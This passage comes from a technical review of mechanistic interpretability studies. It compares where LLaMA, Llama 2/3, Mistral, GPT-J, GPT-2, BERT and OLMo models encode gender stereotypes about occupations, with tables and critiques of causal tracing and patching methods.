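Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the trace on LLaMA 13B, 30B and 65B and found similar patterns, shifted according to the number of layers. Across model sizes, they place the strongest gender bias in roughly the first 15% of layers and between 65% and 93% of the way up. The table converts these percentages to layer numbers and adds the regression for each intact model.

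| Model | Layers | a_s | a_f | b | a_s divided by a_f | First 15% | 65–93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 0.235 | 0.320 | 0.072 | 0.73 | up to about 5 | about 21–29 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.070 | 0.77 | up to about 6 | about 26–37 |
| LLaMA 30B | 60 | 0.265 | 0.343 | 0.092 | 0.77 | up to about 9 | about 39–55 |
| LLaMA 65B | 80 | 0.249 | 0.316 | 0.095 | 0.79 | up to about 12 | about 52–74 |

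The largest LLaMA model is nine times the size of the smallest but about as stereotyped. The stereotypical slope rises from 7B to 13B and then falls slightly, while its ratio to the definitional slope rises from 0.73 to 0.79. The general lean towards "he" is also a little stronger in the two largest models. On these prompts, larger LLaMA models don't rely more on a word's meaning, relative to its stereotype, than smaller ones do.

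The regions move higher in deeper models, which suggests that they correspond to stages of processing. If the layer number itself mattered, the upper region of the 65B model would still be around layers 18–25, less than a third of the way up its 80 layers.

The boundaries of the upper region are less certain than they look in the table. For LLaMA 7B, the range of 65% to 93% corresponds to layers 21–29, but the researchers put the peak at layers 18–25 in the main text. The two ranges share only five layers. The researchers also report the same percentages as the result of a search for the settings at which the edit worked best, so "mid-upper" may partly describe where an edit is effective, not only where the trace found a peak. It is probably safest to place the region somewhere between just over half and nine tenths of the way through the model.

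### Stereotype and definition inside the same layers

Even if the two kinds of gender are in the same layers, they might occupy different parts of the vectors there. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, looked for such a separation in Llama 2 13B, from the next generation of the same family. They focused on mid-upper layers based on their earlier work, without running another causal trace, and examined MLP layers 26 to 37 out of 40.

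The analysis has three steps:

1. Run two sets of prompts. One combines 219 occupations without definitional gender with 11 templates, for 2,409 prompts. The other uses words such as "king" and "queen" in the same templates, for 286 prompts. Record what each MLP layer does with them.
2. For each prompt, use 20 steps of optimisation to find the MLP output that would make a particular pronoun as likely as possible.
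3. Measure how the layer's actual outputs vary together with these gendered target outputs (their covariance), and divide the result into separate directions in the layer's vector space, called dimensions. Each dimension has a certain amount of stereotypical covariance and a certain amount of definitional covariance.

In every layer, a few dimensions had high definitional covariance. The stereotypical covariance was spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions. (In an appendix, the researchers write "stereotypical" for both patterns, but the main text makes clear that the concentrated one is definitional.)

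Limisiewicz and colleagues then sorted the dimensions into those to keep and those to erase. They kept a dimension if its stereotypical covariance was very small compared with its definitional covariance, using a cutoff of 0.05. These are the results for five of the twelve layers:

| Layer of Llama 2 13B | Dimensions kept | Definitional covariance kept | Stereotypical covariance kept | Dimensions erased |
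|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 12 | 30.6% | 0.4% | 712 |
| 28 | 22 | 37.6% | 1.0% | 782 |
| 31 | 12 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 304 |
| 34 | 21 | 38.7% | 0.8% | 716 |
| 36 | 20 | 46.0% | 1.1% | 406 |

In layer 26, each of the 12 kept dimensions accounts for about 2.6% of the definitional covariance, and each of the 712 erased ones for about 0.1%. So a small part of the layer responds to "king" and "queen" but hardly at all to stereotypes about occupations.

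But the two signals also overlap. In all twelve layers, between 54% and 69% of the definitional covariance was in the dimensions that the researchers erased as stereotypical. The model seems to represent "king is male" and "lifeguards are usually male" largely in the same way, with a smaller component used only for words that are gendered by definition. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the two signals are probably correlated, because the distinction is often vague in the training data and depends on context.

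The number of stereotypical dimensions fluctuates with depth. It is above 700 in layers 26–30, drops to 304 in layer 31, climbs back to 716 in layer 34 and ends at 409 in layer 37. There is no sign that the stereotype is especially easy to isolate in any single layer in this range.

Some of the contrast between few and many dimensions could come from the word lists. The researchers report using 13 pairs of definitional words, though their appendix lists 23, and 219 occupations. A signal estimated from so few words can spread across fewer dimensions. Definitional pairs such as "king" and "queen" also differ in little besides gender, whereas occupations such as "nurse" and "lifeguard" differ in many ways. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of definitional words and occupations would show how much of the concentration remains.

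Covariance alone doesn't show that a dimension influences the pronoun, but the edits offer some evidence that the selected dimensions do. When the edit spared them, Llama 2 13B had a definitional slope of 0.206, compared with 0.159 when the edit spared none. The stereotypical slope was also slightly higher, at 0.119 instead of 0.098.

For Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers report only the regression on the whole model. The stereotypical slopes of the three intact models are 0.234 (Llama 2 7B), 0.244 (Llama 2 13B) and 0.262 (Llama 3 8B), within the range of the original LLaMA family or just below it. Two generations of new training data and methods evidently made little difference to how closely the pronouns follow the stereotypes. We can't tell from these figures whether the stereotypes are in the same layers as before.

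The layer analysis also leaves out the lower layers, so it can't confirm that the mid-upper layers convey less definitional gender than the layers near the input. That difference was one of the two original reasons for choosing the mid-upper layers, and the evidence for it is still the trace of the first LLaMA models.

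## Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral: swapping one occupation for another

Prakash and Lee worked mainly on the lower layers and used swap patching instead of noise. In three 32-layer models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), they copied MLP outputs from a prompt about one occupation into a prompt about another. In Llama 3 and Mistral, replacing the outputs of five lower MLP layers at the last occupation token usually changed which pronoun the model preferred. This location agrees with the lower-layer peaks in GPT-J and the first LLaMA models. It is harder to establish whether the patch transfers only a gender or most of the other occupation.

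### Occupations, templates and measure

| | Full list |
|---|---|
| Male occupations (40) | accountant, analyst, architect, astronomer, athlete, basketball player, bodybuilder, captain, cyclist, developer, doctor, economist, engineer, entrepreneur, firefighter, footballer, geologist, golfer, historian, jogger, lawyer, manager, officer, physicist, pilot, professor, programmer, psychologist, researcher, runner, scientist, sheriff, soldier, sprinter, surgeon, swimmer, tennis player, weightlifter, wrestler, writer |
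| Female occupations (15) | beautician, childcare worker, cosmetologist, dancer, hairdresser, homemaker, librarian, makeup artist, manicurist, nanny, nurse, nutritionist, receptionist, skincare specialist, teacher |
| Templates with "that" (4) | The [occupation] said / yelled / whispered / wished that |
| Templates with "because" (11) | The [occupation] ate / ran / drove / slept / cried / laughed / went home / stayed up / was fired / was promoted / yelled because |

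Combining every occupation with every template gives 825 prompts, of which 600 concern male occupations.

Five of the templates use verbs that pushed the first LLaMA model strongly towards "he": "yelled" (in two templates), "slept", "was fired" and "was promoted". Swapping the occupation leaves the verb unchanged, so the verb alone can't explain a change of pronoun, but it does affect how large a change the patch has to produce.

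That matters because the measure is binary. Prakash and Lee check whether "he" or "she" has the higher logit, and count a patch as a success if it reverses the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "she" leads by 2 after "The nurse laughed because" and "he" leads by 1 after "The wrestler laughed because". A patch that cuts the lead of "she" from 2 to 0.1 makes almost two thirds of the full change between the two prompts, but counts as a failure. On a prompt where "she" leads by only 0.1 before patching, a trivial change can count as a success.

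Before patching, the three models prefer the stereotypical pronoun on 99% or 100% of the professions prompts, so there is almost always a stereotypical order to reverse. (Prakash and Lee define this score as the share of anti-stereotypical preferences, but their results make sense only the other way round.)

### Replacing five MLP layers

The researchers first ran a small trial with five random combinations of a template, a male occupation and a female occupation. Each time, they copied the early-layer residual stream at the occupation from one prompt to the other, which often reversed the pronouns. When they copied MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, the lower MLP layers accounted for most of the effect.

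The main experiment uses only two donors:

1. Put "wrestler" and "nanny" into each template, run the model, and store every MLP output at the last occupation token.
2. Run another occupation in the same template, replacing its MLP outputs at that position with those of the donor of the opposite stereotype. "The lawyer laughed because" receives outputs from "nanny", and "The nurse laughed because" receives outputs from "wrestler".
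3. Check whether "he" and "she" have changed order.

In Llama 3 and Mistral, replacing the output of a single layer between 1 and 6 reversed many prompts. Replacing the outputs of layers 1 to 5 together reversed 75% of prompts in Llama 3 and 73% in Mistral. Reversals were rarer in Llama 2, both for single layers and for groups, but Prakash and Lee give no percentage for Llama 2 in the text.

It isn't clear whether their layer 1 is the first layer or the second, because the software library they used counts from zero. Either way, the five layers lie within the first fifth of the model. In LLaMA 7B, the noise-based trace pointed to layers 0–5 at the occupation, which is nearly the same range.

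The percentages combine two directions of change, and most of the prompts are male. If the researchers used all 825 prompts, a patch that changed every male occupation to "she" and no female occupation to "he" would score 73%. To reach the reported figures, at least 63% to 66% of the male prompts must have reversed, but the rate for female prompts could be anywhere from below 10% to 100%. Separate figures would be useful because models that lean towards "he" by default might change more easily in one direction than the other.

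The results also depend on the choice of "wrestler" and "nanny" as donor words. Both occupations are strongly stereotyped, which makes the words effective donors, but the experiment does not show how often "historian" or "dancer" would have reversed the same prompts.

### When one position is too few

The patch didn't work on some prompts, and Prakash and Lee suspected that the occupation's other tokens were responsible. "Entrepreneur" is split into "entrepr", "ene" and "ur", so replacing MLP outputs at "ur" leaves the first two positions unchanged, and attention at "because" can read from those directly. Attention in the lower layers can also carry information from "entrepr" to "ur", and the patch doesn't replace attention outputs.

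To test this, the researchers looked for donor occupations associated with the opposite gender that had the same number of tokens. When they replaced the MLP outputs at all the tokens of "entrepreneur" with those from "librarian", the pronouns reversed. This supports their explanation, although they changed the donor as well as the number of positions. Patching only the last token of "entrepreneur" with the last token of "librarian" would have shown which change mattered.

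The problem affects more than a few rare words. Prakash and Lee give "nurse" as an example of a multi-token occupation, and five of their 55 occupations are phrases. In "skincare specialist", the last occupation token belongs to "specialist", but the female association presumably comes mostly from "skincare". Similarly, the patch leaves "basketball" in place in "basketball player".

Tokenisation might help explain the weaker result in Llama 2. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, note that Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 one of 128,000, so Llama 2 splits more words. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B has a vocabulary about as small as Llama 2's and reversed almost as often as Llama 3.

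### A different gender or a different occupation?

Prakash and Lee conclude that the patch changes the gender and keeps the occupation. There are reasons to doubt this even before looking at the patched models' outputs.

Take a single-token occupation such as "lawyer", and suppose layer 1 is the first layer. After the patch, the residual stream at that position in layer 5 is

h(patched) = embedding of "lawyer" + recomputed attention outputs + MLP outputs for "nanny"

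The swap replaces everything the first five MLP layers would have added about lawyers, whether it concerns gender, courtrooms or clients, with what those layers add for nannies. The embedding still identifies the word as "lawyer", and higher MLP layers may derive some of its properties again, but from a mixture of the two occupations.

Research on how models assemble words suggests that these layers handle much more than gender. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies twelve models and traces the assembly of words split into several tokens to the first 6–30% of layers. Attention sends a weak signal from the preceding token to the last one, and the MLP in layer 1 combines it with the last token's embedding. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) likewise finds that MLP layers are central to rebuilding a word, and that the whole word appears in their outputs a few layers before it appears in the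 residual stream. Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, information about the individual tokens quickly disappears from the last position of a multi-token word. They interpret this as a by-product of forming a representation of the whole word.

If the lower MLP layers identify the word, swapping their outputs would change the pronoun simply because the representation at that position would now be close to that of "nanny". This argument is weaker for single-token occupations, which don't have to be assembled from several tokens.

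Another of Prakash and Lee's experiments shows the difficulty. Llama 3 8B tends to complete "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with words such as "wife". They replaced the layer 1 MLP output at "dishes" with the output at "car" from a matching sentence. The probability of "woman" fell, and the top predictions became words like "owner", "car", "driver" and "man". They take this as evidence that the layer 1 MLP derives the feature "woman". But "car" is among the new predictions, so the patch carried over the object along with any gender information. When they patched in the output for "road" instead, the predictions changed to "residents", "municipality" and "government", which also fit the object.

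Prakash and Lee directly tested whether the patched models retained the original occupation. For each model, they randomly selected 20 prompts on which the patch had reversed the pronouns, generated 30 tokens from each with the patch applied, and checked whether the text still fitted that occupation. They ran the same check for the attention-output patch described below.

| Patch and outcome | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
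|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers 1–5: original occupation retained | 75% | 40% | 55% |
| MLP layers 1–5: pronouns switched in the text | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention: original occupation retained | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| Attention: pronouns switched in the text | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers write in the main text that the occupation appears in most cases after the MLP patch, but the appendix reports 8 of 20 cases for Llama 3. Of the three models, the one with the fewest reversals retains the occupation most often. One would expect this if the patch worked by replacing the occupation, though three models are too few to establish that.

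The figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for 8 cases out of 20 runs from about 19% to 64%. The researchers also counted nonsensical and ambiguous text as not retained, which lowers the rate, and they report no comparison with unpatched text. Thirty tokens often contain little about anyone's job. In one example, the intact Llama 3 continues a prompt about an architect by describing a man standing on the roof of a building.

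Other features of the test could raise the rate. After the patch, Llama 3 continues the architect prompt with "she is a thief" and then repeats "The architect yelled that". The word "architect" is still there, but a model can copy a word from its prompt without retaining anything about what architects do. A better test would also check for signs of the donor occupation, which some continuations after the attention patch may contain. In one, a lawyer wishes that a child could see the child's mother, which could refer to a custody case or could come from "nanny". In another, a cosmetologist is a former member of the Russian army.

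Gender and occupation may still be separable inside the model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tried to separate them in Llama 2 7B by swapping only part of the residual stream at the last occupation token in layer 7. They trained a method to find directions there that would change the pronoun associated with an occupation while preserving the model's answers about its duties, industry and workplace. On occupations not used in training, the swap produced the donor's gender in 70% of cases and preserved the other answers in 85%. On occupations used in training but placed in new prompts, the figures were 85.5% and 81%.

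A swap at this position can change the gender and mostly keep the occupation, but finding the right directions took training for both goals. Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the whole vector. This scored 40.5% on unfamiliar items, compared with 60.1% for their best method, averaged over cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. The score is the average of how often the intended property changes and how often the others survive. Prakash and Lee's patch is closer to whole-vector replacement, since it replaces the entire output of each of five MLP layers. In a different model, Gemma 2 9B, Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reduced gender stereotypes about professions without impairing the recognition of names, which is further evidence that a stereotype can be removed selectively.

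### From the occupation to the final token

Attention has to carry whatever the lower MLP layers add at the occupation to the final token. Prakash and Lee first estimated the layer at which it arrives using the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's residual stream into logits as though it were the last layer's output. More than 70% of prompts showed the stereotypical order by layer 20 in Llama 3 and by layer 22 in Llama 2 and Mistral.

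They then looked for the attention heads responsible (each attention component has many heads working in parallel). Testing every head separately would have been slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap from gradients. They ranked the heads at positions after the occupation and swapped in the donor's activations for the top 10 to 100. No prompt reversed in any of the three models.

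Heads in the same layer had similar scores, apart from the top one, which suggested to the researchers that the copying is spread over whole layers. They therefore replaced all the attention in every layer that contained at least one of the top heads. With the top 90 heads and a limit at layer 20, they replaced attention in an average of 15 layers in Llama 3 and 18 in the other two models.

| Pronoun order reversed after replacing | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
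|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in selected layers up to 20 | about 70% | 80% | under 50% |
| Attention in selected layers up to 25 | 85% | not reported | 83% |
| MLPs from layer 21 up, final token | 0% | at most 7% | 3% |

Including all layers reversed the prediction on the remaining prompts, which follows from the model's design. The tokens after the occupation are the same in both prompts, so their embeddings are identical. If every attention output at these positions comes from the nanny prompt, the MLP layers there receive the same input as in that prompt and produce the same output. The final prediction is then the same as for the nanny prompt.

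Replacing 15 to 18 of the first 20 layers is fairly close to this guaranteed result, so the high percentages are weak evidence for particular "bias copying" heads. The effect of the depth limit is more informative. In Mistral, raising the limit from layer 20 to layer 25 increased reversals from under half to 83%, so much of the transfer seems to happen between roughly 65% and 80% of the way through the network. In Llama 3, most prompts reversed without replacements in those layers.

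More recent work also suggests that the route is diffuse in Llama models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that state a technician's pronoun, mention a customer with another pronoun, and then return to the technician. They identified the heads that retrieve the technician's pronoun and disabled them. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the top 11 heads lowered accuracy only from 100% to 96%, the same drop as disabling 11 random heads. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, disabling 11 heads lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%.

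The task is different, since the prompt supplies the pronoun and the model only has to retrieve it. But Trinley and colleagues argue that stereotypes use the same route as stated pronouns. If so, Prakash and Lee's failure to find a small set of heads may be due to the models they chose, and a similar search in OLMo might succeed. Prakash and Lee also mention that when researchers patch some heads, others may compensate, which would make the patched heads look less important than they are.

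### MLP layers from 21 up

Prakash and Lee suggest that lower and middle MLP layers at the final token turn the copied information into a pronoun preference, and that higher layers then amplify the gap between "he" and "she". For the occupation prompts, they tested only the higher layers. Replacing the outputs of all MLP layers from 21 up at the final token almost never changed the order of the two pronouns.

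This shows that these layers don't usually determine which pronoun gets the higher logit. It doesn't test amplification, because counting reversals doesn't measure the size of the gap. If the upper MLP layers normally increase the logit difference in favor of "she" from 1 to 3, replacing them could reduce it to 1 or less and still leave "she" ahead. There would also be no reversal if the layers had no effect on gender. Reporting the average change in the logit difference would distinguish the two cases.

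In Llama 3 and Mistral, the few reversals occurred mainly for male occupations with "cried because" and for female occupations with "yelled because". Prakash and Lee think these MLP layers associate verbs with gender. But if the donor prompt used the same template, as it did in the main experiment, it contained the same verb, so a pure association between "cried" and women would be present both before and after the swap.

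A simpler explanation is that "he" and "she" start out almost equally likely in these prompts. "Cried" probably pulls a male occupation towards "she", and "yelled" pulls a female one towards "he", so a modest contribution from the upper MLP layers is enough to change which pronoun is more likely. If so, the layers carry some information about the occupation's gender, but too little to overcome the lead that one pronoun has by layer 20 in most prompts.

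This is compatible with the noise-based trace of LLaMA 7B, which found an upper region at layers 18–25 of the final token. But that trace measured partial recovery and did not require the preferred pronoun to change. Its region also begins three layers below those that Prakash and Lee replaced.

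## Prompts that start from a gender cue instead of an occupation

The traces of GPT-J, LLaMA, Llama 3 and Mistral all hide or replace an occupation and measure the effect on a pronoun. Other studies hide or insert a gendered word, a name or another gender cue, and measure what the model predicts about the person. These studies are not further evidence about how "nurse" affects the prediction of "she", although several of them also report large effects in the lower layers.

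A model may use different components to predict "she" after "nurse" than to predict "nurse" after "she". It mostly has to choose between two words when predicting the pronoun, but among hundreds when predicting the occupation. Models can also learn a relation in only one direction. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

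### Noise on the gender word

Xu and colleagues developed a version of causal tracing that they call bias tracing, and ran it on the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. They used 500 samples from StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs stereotyped sentences with anti-stereotyped ones. In one example, "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" becomes anti-stereotyped when "determined" replaces "soft".

The researchers add noise to the gender words, such as "girls". Their score is the absolute difference in log probability between the two sentences:

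D = |log P(stereotyped sentence) − log P(anti-stereotyped sentence)|

Here log P is the average over all the tokens in the sentence. The noise has the usual strength.

At the gender word, restoring MLP outputs in layers 0–5, the first quarter of the model, had a much larger effect than restoring attention outputs, with a peak at layer 5. In the upper layers, the token just before the stereotyped term ("more" in the example) had a large effect.

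| | Occupation trace | Bias tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged word | "nurse" | "girls" |
| What the model predicts | "he" or "she" | "soft" or "determined" |
| Lower-layer MLP peak | Last occupation token | Gender word |
| Upper-layer effect | Final token | Token before the stereotyped term |

Both kinds of trace derive from Meng and colleagues' work on facts and produce an early peak at the damaged word, which is why researchers cite them together. Xu and colleagues, for example, cite the LLaMA trace alongside their own as evidence that bias has a location in the model.

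But a peak at "girls" can't show where a model attaches a gender to "nurse". "Girls" is female by definition, so the model doesn't need a stereotype to determine the word's gender. The lower MLP layers might add associated traits, such as softness, or they might just help identify the word. Much of word identification in general seems to happen in these layers, so damaging any word might produce an early peak.

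The effect at "more" is even less surprising, because the model predicts the stereotyped term at that position. Xu and colleagues compared positions by restoring the residual stream, so restoring the last layer there is bound to have a large effect, as it does at "because" in an occupation prompt. The comparison doesn't show that upper MLP layers produce the effect.

The absolute value causes a further problem, because "soft" and "determined" aren't equally common. Suppose "soft" leads by 1.0 when noise hides the subject. "Girls" raises the lead to 1.5, and "boys" reduces it to 0.5 (all invented numbers). Hiding "girls" then lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.0, but hiding "boys" raises it from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the noise has removed a stereotype both times. An average over many sentences may combine such increases and decreases.

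Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, found by far the largest average indirect effect for gender at the opposite end of the network, in the last of BERT's 12 layers. BERT is a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap. The researchers changed the group or the description in a biased statement, such as by replacing "Mom" with "Dad", rather than adding noise, and then restored one layer at a time.

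Restoring "Mom" alone can't produce this effect, because no attention remains after the last layer to carry information from "Mom" to the masked word. The restoration must have included the position where BERT makes its prediction, where a large effect so close to the output is much less informative. The direction of the trace is also unclear, because the researchers define a bias with "Mom" as the subject but illustrate the trace with a doctor and a nurse.

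### Gender cues without noise

Two studies from 2026 also point to the lower layers. *It's How You Ask* reports swaps between 1,034 pairs of prompts in a 28-layer model. The largest changes in output came from layers 0–7, with an average KL divergence of about 6.4 to 6.6. By layer 22, it had fallen only to 5.4, about 17% below the maximum, so the effect is spread across most of the model. KL divergence also includes changes in the output that have nothing to do with gender.

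*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) is about models that rewrite text in a gendered or neutral form. On one of two test sets, most of the gender-related neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were in the first one to three layers, with a small rise near the end. With other selection methods, more of the neurons were in later layers, but disabling those neurons worked less well. The apparent location therefore depends partly on the selection method, even for the same models and text.

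### A "male" activation in clinical text

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) inserted a gender signal instead of removing one. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, to invent patients with particular conditions. The model made 98% of sarcoidosis patients female, compared with about 64% in US studies, and 94% of multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76%.

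The patch has three steps:

1. Run "The patient is Male" and store the MLP outputs at "Male".
2. Run a request for a patient with, say, multiple sclerosis. At one token and one layer, replace the MLP output with the one for "Male" from the same layer.
3. Calculate (p* − p) / (1 − p), where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. If the patch raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53 (invented numbers), the score is 0.5, meaning that the patch closed half of the distance to certainty.

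The score, averaged over six conditions that OLMo associates with women, was highest at layer 18 and the last token of the condition. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 18 is the 19th of 32, just over halfway through the model. For rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis, an earlier token worked better, perhaps because the model identifies the condition before processing the whole name.

The "Male" patch was ineffective at its normal strength. Ahsan and colleagues had to multiply the activation by at least two, after which every patient became male. They then took activations from conditions that affect only one sex, and finally applied one of these to the Professions prompts:

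| Word supplying the activation | Prompt it went into | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Male" | Sarcoidosis, multiple sclerosis | 1 | Ineffective |
| "Male" | Sarcoidosis, multiple sclerosis | 2 or more | 100% male |
| "preeclampsia" | Colon cancer | 1 | 96% female, up from 8% |
| "preeclampsia" | Colon cancer | 2 | 100% female |
| "prostate" | Occupations followed by "she" | 5 | 25 of 26 changed to male |

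The last row is the most relevant to occupations. Ahsan and colleagues combined 28 female occupations with 17 templates, but OLMo produced a female pronoun for only 46 of the 476 prompts. They used 20 of these to choose the multiplier and tested the patch on the other 26. The patch changed "she" to "he" in "The nurse was fired because she", and a prompt about a teacher's promotion continued with "his exceptional teaching", which still fitted the occupation. The patch failed on one prompt, but that one also switched when they raised the multiplier to seven.

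An activation from "prostate" can change the pronoun OLMo predicts after "nurse". The two prompts have little in common except that a gender can be inferred from each, so OLMo probably represents "male" in a form that is useful across many subjects. When that representation appears at the position of the occupation, OLMo can evidently use it to predict the pronoun.

Ahsan and colleagues inserted a male signal at five times its normal strength, which may override a female association that lower layers have already added to "nurse". The patch's success rate shows that later layers respond to the signal. It provides little evidence of how the original association arose, and doesn't show that layer 18 normally produces it.

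The researchers also tested whether gender affects a medical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. Patching in "Female" instead of "Male" raised the share of positive answers by 3.5 percentage points (plus or minus 2.2). Stating the gender in the prompt had almost the same effect, 3.6 points.

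This patch was also at layer 18, but it replaced the residual stream at the prompt's last token instead of an MLP output at the condition. This put the gender signal directly where the model predicts its answer, bypassing the components that would normally carry it there. The matching layer is therefore weak evidence that the same MLP outputs matter in both directions.

### Whether the two directions share a mechanism

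Research on names and occupations suggests that models use some of the same representations of gender whether a prompt starts from a gender cue or an occupation. It provides much less evidence that they use the same MLP layers to connect gender with occupations.

One reason to expect only partial overlap is that an MLP layer that adds a female association when it receives the vector for "nurse" can't run in reverse. To predict "nurse" after "she", some component has to take a female signal and raise the score of "nurse", probably near the final token. Both processes could use the same female signal even if different weights connect it to the occupation.

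In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) examined how gender and occupation affect each other, using 470 first names, 28 occupations and four models. They used nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find a male-to-female direction in each model's vector space, then measured where each name fell along it.

To test how occupations affect inferred gender, An and colleagues used prompts of the form "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" They compared the vector at the first "Jody", which comes before the occupation, with the one at the second. Stereotypically female occupations moved the name's vector towards the female end in all four models. The answers changed most for ambiguous names, since a strongly male or female name already largely determines the answer.

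To test how gender affects the predicted occupation, the researchers put each name into 270 biographies per occupation and asked the model to identify the job. Llama 3.1 8B recognised dietitians more often when they had female names and pastors more often when they had male names. The correlation between accuracy and how female the name was was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors.

An and colleagues then tested whether a name's position along the gender direction predicted the probability of the correct occupation. Across the 28 occupations, this internal measure correlated moderately with the bias in the model's answers (0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral 7B). So the direction that shifts when the model reads an occupation also partly predicts which occupation it will name.

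"Nurse" is an exception in Llama. Female names made the model noticeably better at recognising nurses (a correlation of 0.66), but the internal measure was only 0.12. An and colleagues didn't alter the vectors, so their results can't establish that movement along the gender direction causes the change in predicted occupation. Names also carry other information, such as age and ethnicity, that could affect the answer.

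A gender cue doesn't always change how a model represents an occupation. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) examines a Dutch BERT model trained from scratch, whose representations of male and female became clearly separable after about 20 passes through the training data. Occupations often stayed on the male side even in an explicitly female context, but adding a female suffix to the occupation word reliably moved them toward the female side. A context word such as "she" may have little effect at the occupation's position, at least in a language that marks gender in some occupation words.

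Judged competence is further removed from "she → nurse", because a model could associate nursing with women without rating women less competent at other jobs. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an "expertise vector" for three Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models by subtracting average activations for novices from those for experts. Adding the vector in Gemma 2 2B raised the share of job candidates the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%.

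They then added "I'm a man" or "I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. Their discussion describes hidden gender effects, but the caption to their main results reports no significant gender differences. Hiring rates for 111 résumés also didn't differ significantly between male and female names. These results offer little evidence of a gender effect on competence, so they give little basis for comparing its mechanism with the occupation traces.

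Shan and Mueller came closest to testing for a shared mechanism. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or eight professions and prompted it to write a gender either before or after each item. Even when the gender came first, the profession had already appeared in the list, so the test doesn't fully reverse "nurse → she" into "she → nurse".

Shan and Mueller identified the internal features that contributed most to assigning genders to names and set them to zero. Gender bias for professions, measured as the KL divergence from an even split between male and female, fell by 6.1%. Most individual professions didn't change at all, while a few, such as cook and CEO, improved. Accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. They conclude that recognising gender and stereotyping professions are independent mechanisms.

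The increase in accuracy makes that conclusion less secure. If removing the features had disabled name recognition and left the stereotypes intact, the two mechanisms would have to be at least partly separate. But name recognition still worked, so other features may have taken over, and the same could be true for professions. To test the overlap for pronouns, one could edit the lower MLP layers until "nurse" no longer made "she" more likely, then check whether "She works as a" still made "nurse" more likely.

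## Why the studies name different layers

The table lists the traces that start from an occupation and end with a pronoun. Depth runs from 0% at the input to 100% at the output.

| Model and study | Damage or swap | Score | MLP layers changed at once | Layers (share of depth) | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, Cai and colleagues | Noise on every token | Absolute gap | 10 | Lower layers | Last occupation token |
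| GPT-2 XL, Cai and colleagues | Noise on every token | Absolute gap | 10 | Lower layers | Last occupation token |
| GPT-2 XL, second MLP contribution | Same | Same | 10 | Around layer 35 (73%) | Not stated |
| LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues | Noise on the occupation | Regression slopes | 1 | 0–5 (0–19%) | Occupation |
| LLaMA 7B, second region | Same | Same | 1 | 18–25 (56–81%) | Final token |
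| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, Prakash and Lee | Swap of occupations | Order reversal | 5 | 1–5 (first fifth) | Last occupation token |
| Llama 2 7B, same study | Same | Same | 5 | 1–5, with fewer reversals | Last occupation token |
| All three models, same study | Same | Same | All from 21 up | Top third, almost no reversals | Final token |

All of these traces point to the lower layers at the occupation. Cai and colleagues name no peak layer, but the layers they later edited lie roughly 10% to 30% of the way through GPT-J. The only clear mid-upper region is at the final token in LLaMA 7B, and the same trace also shows a lower region at the occupation. "Lower" and "mid-upper" mostly describe different token positions, so the studies disagree much less than their abstracts suggest.

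### Upper MLP layers at the final token

The remaining disagreement is about the upper MLP layers at the final token, which matter in the LLaMA 7B trace but almost never change the order of the pronouns in the swap tests.

Both results could be right, because the LLaMA trace registers partial recovery and the swap tests count only reversals.

Suppose that "she" leads "he" by 3 logits after "The nurse laughed because", with 2 coming from attention and the lower MLP layers and 1 from the upper MLP layers. For "wrestler", the same numbers favour "he". These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that contributions add up. Swapping in the upper MLP outputs from "wrestler" reduces the lead of "she" from 3 to 2 − 1 = 1. "She" is still ahead, so the swap counts as a failure. In a noise experiment, restoring the same upper layers would raise the lead from 0 to 1, a third of the full preference.

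The studies also used different models, and neither ran both tests on the same model. Swapping layers 18–25 in LLaMA 7B and measuring the change in the logit difference would be a good way to find out why the studies name different layers.

### What the damage removes

| Method | What it removes | Sites it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
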